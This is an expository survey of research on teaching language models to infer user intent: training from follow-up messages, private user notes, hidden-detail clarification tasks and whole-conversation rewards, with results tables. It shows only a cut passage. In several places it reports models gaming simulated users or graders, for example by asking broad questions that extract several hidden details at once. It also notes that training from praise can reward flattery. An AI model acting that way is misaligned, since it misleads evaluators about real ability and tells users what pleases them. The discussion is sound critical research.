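In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the stronger model from the rewriting step. They first used GPT-4o to find messages in WildChat in which users retried a task with feedback or new details. In one example, a user who had received 20 themes for a summer camp wrote, "give me 20 more make them creative". Llama 3.1 8B, the model in training, then revised the earlier reply to satisfy the follow-up. The researchers discarded any revision that a reward model, which scores the quality of replies, rated below the original. They used the remaining pairs of original and revised replies for preference training with DPO, along with a summary of up to five points on how each user liked the assistant to respond.

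As a control, Llama wrote a new reply without seeing the follow-up or its first attempt. The table shows win rates in percent. In the WildChat test, OpenAI's o3 judged, from the user's point of view, whether a reply was better than ChatGPT's original reply.

| Training | WildChat test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 51.2 |

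On Arena-Hard, rewriting from scratch produced 28.7 of the 29.9 points gained. On the WildChat test, the follow-up added 5.7 of the 19.5 points, so it does carry information about what particular users want, but that information barely affects the score on a general benchmark. Much of the gain also depended on the reward model. Without it and the other quality filters, training on guided rewrites raised the WildChat score by only 2.5 points.

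These pairs have a further weakness. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced its replies with Llama's but kept the users' messages. The users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies, so their complaints may not fit Llama's.

Liu, Zhang and Choi took conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user had complained. For each one, a stronger model wrote two new replies, one using the complaint and one using only the original request. When a reward model could see the complaint, it preferred the reply that used it in only 48% of cases. Training on the content of complaints helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

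### Learning from follow-ups without rewriting

A rewrite teaches a model about one conversation. *WildReward* instead uses follow-ups to train a reward model, which can then score replies to requests no user has commented on. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort WildChat follow-ups into five levels and dropped the middle one, which was neutral or unclear. The other four became scores:

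1. The user rejects the reply.
2. The user corrects an error.
3. The user engages with the reply, for example by asking a related question.
4. The user says they are satisfied.

This left 186,000 replies with a score. For each reply, the reward model learns to estimate the probability that the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them up:

reward = 1 + P(score > 1) + P(score > 2) + P(score > 3)

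If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is the model's expected score for the user's reaction.

The 8-billion-parameter version matched or beat much larger reward models on several tests, but trailed most of them on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Peng and colleagues then used it to choose the better and worse of Llama 3.1 8B's replies during preference training. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model instead.

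Users often react angrily when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the first round of labelling counted that anger against the refusal. The researchers found just 572 such labels and corrected them. In a test with the smaller 4-billion-parameter version, leaving out this correction cut accuracy at recognising proper refusals from 90.4% to 28.5%.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with both the sorting and the rewriting. Their method runs the same model twice over an existing reply. The first time, the model sees the conversation up to that reply. The second time, it also sees the user's next message. For each word, or piece of a word, the training signal is

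log [ P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of the extra word "water" is 0.4 before the objection is added to the model's input and 0.1 afterwards. The signal for that word is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, so training makes it less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its signal is about +0.41, so training makes it more likely. In the examples the researchers examined, an unrelated follow-up, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, changed the probabilities very little, so the model learned almost nothing from it.

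The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of answers to instructions, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Training on the same number of unfiltered WildChat conversations gave scores of 50.7% and 84.5%, but performance on hard coding and mathematics prompts fell slightly. These gains are modest, but they required no stronger model, reward model or labels. The method also adapted the model quickly to individual tastes. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original, though another language model played the user in that experiment.

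### What a follow-up leaves unclear

All these methods assume that the next message reveals what was wrong with the last reply, or that nothing was. Estimates of how often this happens differ, even within WildChat. Peng and colleagues found that users openly expressed praise or criticism in 18% of follow-ups. Jin, Xu and colleagues found that users retried a task with feedback in about 36%. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. The last sample is small, but most of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counts as feedback.

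The same kind of message sometimes receives opposite labels. For example, in a conversation about a fictional world, a user asks what it means to wear a hood there, then asks how different social classes see the practice. Jin, Xu and colleagues count the second question as feedback on an inadequate answer, and would rewrite the first answer to cover social classes. Peng and colleagues treat related questions as a sign of engagement, so the first answer would probably get a good score. Both readings are plausible, and it's impossible to tell from the message alone which is right. GPT-4o had even less information in the 2025 study, because its instructions included two of the user's requests but not the assistant's reply between them.

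Praise is rare, at about 1% of messages, and users sometimes give it for the wrong reasons. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the requests behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request. None of these studies measured flattery, but it could enter the labels in the same way. If someone asks for an opinion of their business plan and thanks the assistant for an overly kind one, the log records a satisfied user. Methods that use only complaints could also reward flattery, since a user who objects to fair criticism would produce a training pair that favours the softer answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their signal cannot separate good-faith feedback from attempts to steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers.

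The greatest difficulty in using follow-ups to reduce unwarranted assumptions is that they often contain information the model could not have had. The YES or NO complaint points to an instruction the model ignored, so correcting the first answer is fair. But the person who asked for a smaller figure and got a narrower image wrote back, "I meant the file size." Rewriting the first reply to compress the file would train the model to treat compression as the right response to "Make the figure smaller", although nothing in those words supports it over changing the dimensions.

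Across many users, such pairs would conflict and leave the model favouring the most common meaning. Its guesses would become more accurate, but it wouldn't learn to tell the user that it is guessing. The rewriting instructions in the 2025 study could make this worse because they tell the model not to mention the feedback, so a detail that the user gave only later appears in the better reply as if it had been known all along. It would be better to train the model on replies that ask which meaning the user has in mind or state the one it chose. The instructions call for neither, and the general benchmarks in these studies would not show whether training had made the models more or less likely to reply in these ways.

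### Asking users to write down their thoughts

Users may also be dissatisfied without saying so. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to make private notes while using a chatbot, to find out what they left unsaid. The dataset, released in May 2026, contains 2,155 conversations with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes. The median conversation has eight messages, compared with two in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

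The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After giving consent, each person worked through a tutorial and passed a short quiz. They then chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes to work on each with one of 20 language models. They did not know which model they were using. They could click a button under each of their own messages to note why they sent it, and a button under each reply to note their reaction. The model never received these notes. Participants later described what they had done and what they had expected, and answered questions about their background and use of AI.

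GPT-5.4 sorted the notes into seven types of reason and five types of reaction.

| Note | Type | Share of its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The goal or motive behind the task | 36.9% |
| Reason | Continuing or refining the task | 21.4% |
| Reason | The user's situation, preferences or constraints | 13.1% |
| Reason | What the answer should contain | 11.5% |
| Reason | How the answer should look or sound | 5.0% |
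| Reason | Changing the task; greetings and other remarks (two types) | 12.1% |
| Reaction | Clear approval | 72.2% |
| Reaction | Missing or irrelevant content | 11.9% |
| Reaction | Unsuitable style or presentation | 6.4% |
| Reaction | Too much, too little or too broad | 6.1% |
| Reaction | Approval with a small reservation | 3.4% |

Nearly a quarter of the reactions express dissatisfaction, and users never told the assistant about much of it. One man asked for a three-day training plan, and the assistant supplied it along with advice on nutrition, supplements and cardio. He then asked for a five-day diet, as a satisfied user might, but he wrote in his private note, "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition." A method that treats related follow-ups as approval would have rewarded the reply that annoyed him.

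Participants mostly carried on with the task, whatever their reaction. GPT-5.4 rated how well their next message conveyed that reaction on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and the average was 2.00. Messages conveyed the reasons behind them better, averaging 3.22, but still only in part.

### Can models infer what users wrote in their notes?

The researchers gave three leading models of the time, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the conversation up to a given message and asked them to infer the user's reason for sending it. For reactions, the researchers also included the user's next message if there was one. A different model then scored each inference against the real note from 1 to 5.

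| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

A score of 2 means minimal overlap with the note, and 3 means a partial match that misses the note's main point. In one failure, a learner asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches do, then "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 took "it" to mean knowledge of the switches, but the learner's note was about avoiding arrest and the safety of learning alone.

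These scores do not show how much of the failure was due to the models. The conversation may not contain the information in the note, in which case even a perfect reader would score badly, and the study did not test how well people could do. The instructions also required a single sentence, so a model that considered two readings equally likely had to pick one. An assistant ought to disclose that kind of guess or check it with the user.

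The notes also vary in what they explain. A student getting help with time management added that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude inferred that the student wanted advice on handling interruptions. According to the note, the student felt close to a solution and had remembered another problem that would help personalise it. The judge gave Claude 1 out of 5, although its inference would have been good enough for an assistant deciding how to reply.

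A second test measured whether the notes help predict the user's next message. Each model predicted the message twice, once from the conversation alone and once with the notes added, and a judge scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for how close it was to the real message. With the notes, the average score rose from 21.6 to 30.6. Claude's score rose the most, from 21.3 to 35.5.

In a conversation about a trip to Paris, the assistant wrote a long itinerary and asked about dates and budget. Without the user's notes, two of the models predicted that the user would give details of the trip, and the third predicted a question about how long to go for. The user had noted that there was too much information, and with this note all three predicted a request for a shorter list. The user actually asked for the top three things to do. Notes could also mislead the models. When someone learning the piano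 wrote in their notes that they disliked all the bullet points, Gemini used the notes to predict a complaint about formatting, but the user never mentioned it to the assistant.

The gain shows that the notes contain information missing from the conversation, but two features of the test probably make it larger than it would be in real use. The researchers kept only cases in which a model had rated the notes at least 4 out of 5 for how much they revealed. Participants could also write notes at any time, so some may have recorded a reaction after sending the message that the models had to predict. A deployed assistant would not have the notes and would have to infer them, which models did poorly in the first test.

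### Training on the notes

In its training experiment, *ThoughtTrace* used the notes in place of follow-up messages. GPT-5.4 used each note to improve a reply that had provoked a dissatisfied reaction. DPO then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to prefer the new reply to the original. For comparison, *ThoughtTrace* also trained the same model on rewrites guided by users' next messages, once with the same conversations and once with WildChat. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, adjusted for the effects of style on the judge.

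| Training | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.5% |
| Next messages, WildChat | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| Next messages, *ThoughtTrace* | 450 | 43.6% |
| Private notes, *ThoughtTrace* | 1,000 | 48.1% |

The version trained on notes scored 4.5 points higher than the one trained on messages from the same conversations, but it also had more than twice as many pairs. The researchers allowed this difference on purpose, because finding more dissatisfaction is one of the advantages of collecting notes. The comparison is a fair test of which source is more useful per conversation, but showing that a note makes a better correction than a message would require equal numbers of pairs.

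The larger gain, from 22.5% to 48.1%, is harder to credit to the notes. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than Qwen3.5-4B and wrote the better reply in every pair, so the small model could have improved a great deal just by learning from GPT-5.4's replies. The experiment had no control in which GPT-5.4 rewrote the same replies without any note or message. The 2025 study had such a control, in which Llama rewrote its own replies, and that control produced nearly the whole gain on Arena-Hard.

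A higher win rate also doesn't mean that the model assumes less, because Arena-Hard measures the general quality of answers to well-defined questions, which leave little to assume. A model could do better on it by reasoning more carefully or explaining more clearly, and still resize the figure without asking what "smaller" meant. To test for unwarranted assumptions, the researchers would have needed to give each model requests that lacked essential details and count how often it guessed silently, stated its guess or asked. The training also used only the reactions, not the reasons, which come closest to intention labels.

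The researchers name three limits of the notes. Participants were paid recruits who were younger and better educated than the general population, although the researchers consider them similar to frequent users of AI. The notes capture only thoughts that people are aware of and can put into words. Knowing that they will have to explain themselves may also change how people behave. They may, for instance, adopt clearer goals or more extreme preferences because these are easier to write down. This matters most for users like the essay writer who had no particular tone in mind. When asked for a reason, such a person may settle on one for the sake of the note, and a model trained on that note would learn to infer a definite intention where there had been none.

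## Building training data by hiding part of a complete request

Private notes record what users left unsaid, but researchers have to recruit people to write them. A cheaper way to get intention labels is to take a complete description of what someone wants, remove some of the details and use those as the labels. A program can then check whether an assistant found out each missing detail. The Lost in Conversation experiment also split up complete instructions, but only to test models. Pranav M R and colleagues used this method to train a model to ask better questions, then tried it with people.

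### From a full description to an incomplete request

The researchers worked on image generation, where requests usually leave a lot open. They started with DOCCI, a collection of photographs with very detailed descriptions written by people. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, split each description into separate details. For each detail, it wrote a yes/no check, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?", and assigned a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the picture would change if the detail were different. Of 2,000 descriptions, 479 produced at least 20 details. The researchers used 290 of those descriptions for training, 111 for choosing the best version of the model and 78 for testing.

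For each description, a program hid between 1 and 15 details. It picked them at random but favoured those with higher weights, so on any one draw a detail weighted 0.8 was twice as likely to be picked as one weighted 0.4. Gemini then wrote a request of one to three sentences that contained all the remaining details and none of the hidden ones.

One test description is of a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole. The request mentions the sign's shape and colour, the shadows on it, and a light pole with two birds. It leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign (weight 0.9), the blue sky (0.7) and the gap between the birds (0.6).

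### The assistant and the simulated user

Qwen3-8B plays the assistant in three roles, each with its own instructions. In the ask role, it writes one short question. In the decide role, it decides whether to ask another. In the compose role, it writes a full description of 100 to 180 words, which an image generator turns into the picture.

Gemini plays the user. It has the complete description but answers only what the assistant asks, in a sentence or two. If a question covers several things, Gemini is instructed to answer only the most relevant one. If a question is entirely open, it tells the assistant to ask about something specific. If the description doesn't contain the answer, it says it has no preference.

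The researchers trained two versions of the assistant. One practised with a patient user who answered every question. The other practised with a user who might stop at any point. If the assistant can ask at most B questions, the probability that this user answers b or fewer is

P(answers ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

With a limit of ten questions, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth. The assistant doesn't know when the user will stop, and the researchers hoped this uncertainty would teach it to ask the most useful questions first.

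### Rewarding what the assistant finds out

When the conversation is over, a model judge applies the check for each hidden detail to the assistant's final description. The score is the recovered utility:

recovered utility = weight of the hidden details recovered / weight of all hidden details

Suppose the hidden details have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the final description contains the first two. The recovered utility is 1.5 / 1.8, or about 0.83. If all details count equally, it is 2/3, or about 0.67. Pranav M R and colleagues trained with equal weights because the result is easier to interpret, so the unequal weights affected training only through the choice of which details to hide. They found that both versions of the score ranked their test conditions in the same order.

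In each round of training, the assistant held 32 conversations about each of eight requests. The method compared each conversation's reward with the average for the same request, then made the assistant more likely to write what it had written in the better conversations. This comparison reduces the credit for easy guesses. If nearly all 32 descriptions include a blue sky because most outdoor photographs have one, the sky also raises the average, so including it earns little credit. A question that uncovers the horse and buggy earns more because it helps raise that conversation's reward above the average.

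What the assistant could recover without asking is fixed for each request, so a higher final score also means that its questions were worth more in total, provided it uses the answers well.

However, the reward does not discourage guessing, because a wrong guess about a hidden detail scores zero, the same as leaving the detail out. The compose instructions even require the model to "fill in the most likely choice" where something visually important is still missing, and they do not require it to say which parts it filled in. Training can replace some guesses with answers from the user, but it gives the model no reason to disclose the guesses that remain.

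### Better questions or better guesses

A trained model might score higher because it has learned what photographs usually contain, rather than because it asks better questions. To separate these explanations, the researchers also had each version write its description directly from the request, without asking anything. The table gives the percentage of hidden details recovered on the 78 test descriptions. When questions were allowed, the assistant asked one question per hidden detail, and a patient simulated user answered them all.

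| Version of the assistant | Without questions | With questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 | 12.9 |
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6 | 78.2 | 64.6 |
| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2 | 76.4 | 58.2 |

Training with a patient user didn't improve the model's guesses, but it made its questions five times as productive, which is good evidence that the improvement came from asking. Training with an impatient user had no such clear benefit. Even in tests with impatient users, the model trained that way recovered 65.9%, while the model trained with a patient user recovered 69.1%.

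Both trained versions did worse when they could decide when to stop asking questions. They usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. Training had always fixed the number of questions, so they were never trained to decide when to stop.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by the log probability that the model assigns to the user's real goal after the answer, minus the log probability it assigned before the question. A question therefore earns nothing if the model could already guess the goal. On simulated customer service tasks, an agent succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions and 17.8% with a questioner trained on this reward. When the researchers left out the subtraction, success fell to 12.8%. These differences amount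 to only a handful of the 165 tasks, so they are weak evidence that the subtraction helps.

A model that asks questions can also score well by exploiting the simulated user. Deng and colleagues warn that if the user reveals the goal in reply to a generic question, the model learns to earn rewards without learning to ask useful questions, and they wrote stricter instructions for their own simulated user. Pranav M R and colleagues checked 667 answers to their patient-trained assistant for this problem. The assistant had asked about all but 1% of the hidden details in those answers, but it had learned to ask broadly. In 81% of cases its question had named a topic rather than the particular property, and 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details.

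### The study with people

In a preregistered study, 76 people used both the untrained assistant and the one trained with a patient user. Each person completed six rounds, three with each assistant in random order, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, the participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. The system generated the image only after the questions ended, from a description that the participant never saw.

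The researchers measured how well an image matched the photograph by converting both into lists of numbers and calculating their similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. They compared the final image's score with the score of an image generated from the participant's own prompt to see how much the conversation had improved the match.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in image match | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
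| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Word pieces generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |

Conversations with the trained assistant improved the image almost twice as much and took fewer questions. Its advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions and was not statistically significant when they answered none or one, which again suggests that the advantage came from the questions. The trained assistant also cost less to run, mainly because it reasoned less before each question.

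The improvement with people is small, though. In the simulated tests, training raised the image match by about 0.05, roughly seven times as much. One likely reason is that the participants' prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, so the assistant had less to find out. Participants also answered only about three questions per round with the trained assistant, while the simulated user answered more than eight on average.

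On some measures, training did not help. Among rounds with the same number of answers, the trained assistant was about two seconds slower, well within the margin of error, so it saved time only because people stopped sooner. Its conversations contained more words in total, because each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. The untrained assistant might ask "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one tended to ask what the background should include. A broad question can bring out several details at once, but it leaves more of the work to the user. When the researchers compared the text of the final description directly with the photograph, both assistants scored worse than the participants' own prompts, though the trained one scored better than the untrained one. The researchers suspect that the text's length and specificity affect this score.

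The study did not measure whether participants were happier with the result. Satisfaction should not be inferred from the image scores, or image scores from satisfaction, because people may value being asked questions even when their answers change the result little. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants felt better understood and more satisfied after answering clarifying questions, but they rated the response's usefulness 5.6 on average, compared with 5.4 without questions, and the difference was not significant.

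### Questions before a long research task

Wrong assumptions waste more time when an agent works for half an hour before the user sees anything. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask users questions before a separate research agent searches the web and writes a report.

They began with 50 detailed requests from DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks. GPT-4.1 reduced each request to its general topic and recorded the details it removed as "shallow" intentions. In one example from its instructions, a user wants to compare the ten strongest insurance companies on financing, credibility, growth and dividends, and the shortened request is only for information about the ten companies.

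The "deep" intentions come from the benchmark's scoring criteria. For example, a report might earn credit for identifying future trends even though the original request never mentioned them. The researchers selected criteria that depend on the user's preferred focus, which an agent cannot look up, and treated them as things the user wanted but had not said.

Gemini 3 Pro then turned both kinds of intention into multiple-choice questions and linked the questions in a graph, so some come up only after a particular answer. In a task about how certain firms use AI, an early question is whether the user cares more about the firms' market offerings or their internal strategy. Only a user who chooses internal strategy reaches the question about developing talent. By following different answers through the graphs, the researchers produced 371 sequences of questions and answers from 50 requests, with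 a total of 2,347 turns.

Unlike recovered utility, the reward in this method scores each question separately, so it is a next-turn reward:

reward = 2 × similarity to an intention worth asking about now + format score

The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more, so the best possible reward is 3. The model first trains on the prepared conversations. A second version adds conversations with a simulated user, because the first tended to repeat itself and drift off the subject when a conversation departed from the prepared ones. In these conversations, a penalty replaces the similarity part of the reward if the question repeats an earlier one, is irrelevant or merely restates the request:

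reward = −2 × penalty + format score

The penalty is 2 for the first repeated question and 4 for the next, so a single well-formed question would score −3 the first time the model repeats itself and −7 the second. The penalty for irrelevant questions starts with the second one and also grows. Without the penalties, the share of the model's questions that matched a recorded intention fell from 36% to 13%.

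That 36% was still the best result in the comparison, though it means that almost two-thirds of the trained model's questions asked about something that was not on the list of recorded intentions. With nine questions per conversation, the model covered 27% of the recorded intentions. The strongest alternative matched an intention with 21% of its questions and covered 18%. The paper gives conflicting definitions of these two measures, but only this reading fits the way they change as the number of questions grows.

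The reports improved too. The next table gives overall scores on 50 other tasks from DeepResearch Bench, all with shortened requests.

| Research agent | No questions | Best other questioning method | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | 41.1 | 42.1 |

Much of this gain probably comes from restoring what GPT-4.1 had removed from the requests. With the original requests, asking questions raised the average score by only 1.6 points, from 45.2 to 46.8. The test also favours the method because the simulated user's deep intentions come from the same criteria used to score the report, so the user's answers tell the research agent what the graders are looking for.

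Luo and colleagues also tested the model on a benchmark that avoids both problems. It pairs unshortened tasks with profiles of real users and scores how well each report suits the user. Questions from the trained model raised this score for all four research agents, for example from 5.73 to 6.17 for Qwen's. CollabLLM, an earlier method that also trains on simulated conversations, reached 6.11, so most of the gain did not require the new training data. Simulated users answered the questions in all these tests, and Luo and colleagues did not try the model with people.

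### Are these the details people leave out?

The main weakness of this approach is that a program selects which details to leave out. Someone who wanted a picture of the caution sign would almost certainly mention the horse and buggy and might never think of the light pole. The program left out the horse and buggy but kept the light pole, and such requests are more common because it tends to hide important details. Real users probably omit fewer defining features and more minor ones, so a model trained this way may wrongly predict which details are missing.

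A detail in a description is also not necessarily something a user wants. The DOCCI descriptions record what was in a photograph, such as whether the two birds are sitting apart, but a user who asks for a picture of a road sign may be happy with any arrangement of birds. With equal weights, the assistant gets the same reward for finding out about the birds as for finding out about the horse and buggy, so it can learn to ask questions the user doesn't care about. The study with people could not reveal this problem because participants had to reproduce a photograph, which made every detail relevant.

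*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* provides some evidence about what people omit. It collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared their first queries with their final reworded ones. In the 176 cases where the final query added information, the first had lacked a limit such as a period or place 45% of the time, a precise technical term 37% of the time, and a preference about the answer 33% of the time. The study then used a model to remove the same kinds of information from the final queries. GPT-4o distinguished the resulting queries from ones people had written with 58% and 54% accuracy in two runs, barely better than chance.

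This shows that a program can write convincing incomplete requests if researchers first study what people leave out, but the evidence comes from only three people in technical fields. The simulated user's answers must also be realistic. The junior researchers reworded their queries after reading an answer, so they may have learned the missing technical term from it. If so, a simulated user who has the complete query can supply a term that the real person did not know at the start. Training on such answers would reward the model for asking questions that real users cannot answer.

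Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tackled both problems in software repair, where tests show whether a fix works. They removed different kinds of information from 500 problem reports and estimated how much each kind affected an agent's success. Error messages seemed to matter most. Software versions also had a fairly large effect, although they were missing from only 3% of the incomplete reports the researchers studied. The estimates are too uncertain for a firm ranking. The researchers used them as weights in the reward, instead of a language model's opinion of what is important. They also rewarded questions that the user could plausibly answer, and penalised questions that were generic or already answered in the report.

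Vijayvargiya and colleagues' small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report and raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 36.8%. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions and raised it to 35.6%. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the small model's result fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. Leaving out the importance weights lowered it to 32.0%. A simulated user again answered the questions, and the researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, which a real user might not know.

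Other researchers choose more carefully what to hide. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) uses writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields. It leaves the goal and background in the request, since people normally state those, and hides the expert procedure and the requirements for the finished text. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score how essential each detail is and how easily an agent could guess it, and gives priority to hiding essential details that are hard to guess. It then runs agents on the shortened task several times to see what happens without the detail.

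These trials reveal two kinds of bad example. In the first, the agents succeed every time, so they didn't need to ask about the missing detail. In the second, the shortened request is a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request to find all users. Nothing in the new request suggests that a detail is missing, so rewarding a model for recovering the ages would teach it to question clear instructions. Among 233 shortened office tasks, Pu and colleagues found 15 of the first kind and 18 of the second.

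They also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", can cause agents more trouble than deleting it. Agents often confidently assumed the wrong meaning for the vague phrase, whereas a deletion could leave a gap noticeable enough that they asked about it. Training data made only by deletion may therefore give a model too little practice with the wording most likely to mislead it. Trials like these also need tasks whose results a program can grade. For a picture or an essay, researchers would have to ask the user whether the missing detail mattered.

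## Rewarding the whole conversation instead of the next reply

With a list of hidden details, a program can check what an assistant's questions have uncovered. Most conversations have no such list, so researchers need another way to reward useful questions that a next-turn reward doesn't credit. One solution is a whole-conversation reward, which scores how the conversation turns out.

### Two methods from 2024

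In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for asking questions that made a good final answer more likely. They combined everyday requests with GPT-4's descriptions of invented people. GPT-4 then used each description to write an ideal answer for that person. For example, Zara is an astrophysicist who sails to relax. The ideal answer to her request about a job interview suggests reviewing her latest research and finding a routine as calming as sailing.

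A small model, Mistral 7B, received only the request. It asked up to three questions, and another model answered them in the role of Zara. The score of each conversation was

log P(ideal answer | request, conversation)

The researchers simulated ten conversations for each pair of person and request, kept the highest-scoring one, fine-tuned Mistral on the kept conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72% of the time. Better questions explain only part of the improvement. When the original model wrote the final answers from both sets of conversations, those based on the trained model's questions won at most 57% of the comparisons. The trained model had also learned to make better use of what the user told it.

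One variant, trained only on the questions, lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Another, trained on the ideal answers, began to make things up about the user, because those answers contained facts that were not in the conversation. If Zara never mentions sailing, an answer that brings it up teaches the model to invent hobbies. Training on the model's own answers to the best conversations avoided both problems.

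*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) considers people who type the same question but mean different things. In its example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word "football". Annotators who see only the next reply tend to prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even if the model guessed what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared replies by how many simulated users eventually got the answer they expected.

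Suppose four users ask the same question, two meaning one sport and two meaning another. A direct answer is right for two of them. If a clarifying question leads to the right answer for three, it scores higher, and the model learns to prefer it. If all four users mean the same sport, the direct answer and the clarifying question may both score four out of four. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

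The table shows how well the answers matched what the users expected, measured by F1 score (0 to 100). Wrong answers and missing answers both lower the score.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, questions ranked as next replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

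Ranking questions by their results worked best for all three models. However, Llama 3's score also rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should be little to clarify. The simulated user had access to the expected answer, and the researchers rejected its replies only if they contained that answer outright, so some of the gain probably came from hints in its replies.

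A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3. Its choices matched people's judgements about whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer would succeed. Neither of the 2024 methods was tested with people.

Neither method charged the model for each question, either. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, warn that an agent free to decide when to stop could then go on asking forever, because each answer makes a correct result more likely. One remedy is

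reward = quality of the final answer × γⁿ

where n is the number of questions and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the quality is 0.60 with no questions, 0.80 after one and 0.85 after two. The rewards are then 0.60, 0.72 and 0.69, so the agent does best to ask once.

### CollabLLM and its sampled futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, applied the idea to every kind of reply, including drafts and suggestions. Their method, CollabLLM, continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply, with a language model playing the user. The reward for the reply is the average score of these sampled futures:

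reward = average of (task score − length penalty + interactivity)

The task score compares the final result with what the user wanted, for example by running tests on a program. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the user has to read and write, up to 1. A model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. To limit computation, Wu and colleagues looked only two turns ahead and sampled three possible continuations of the conversation for each reply.

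Suppose someone asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement but doesn't say it should be funny. The assistant can write a formal draft or ask about the tone. The scores in the following table are invented. The length penalty is 0.0001 per token, the rate the researchers used for documents.

| What the reward scores | Task | Length penalty | Interactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, as a next reply | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
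| Question, as a next reply | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Draft, future 1: user settles for it | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Draft, future 2: user asks for a rewrite | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Draft, future 3: user asks for small changes | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Draft, average of futures | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Question, future 1: user wants it funny | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
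| Question, future 2: user has no clear answer | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
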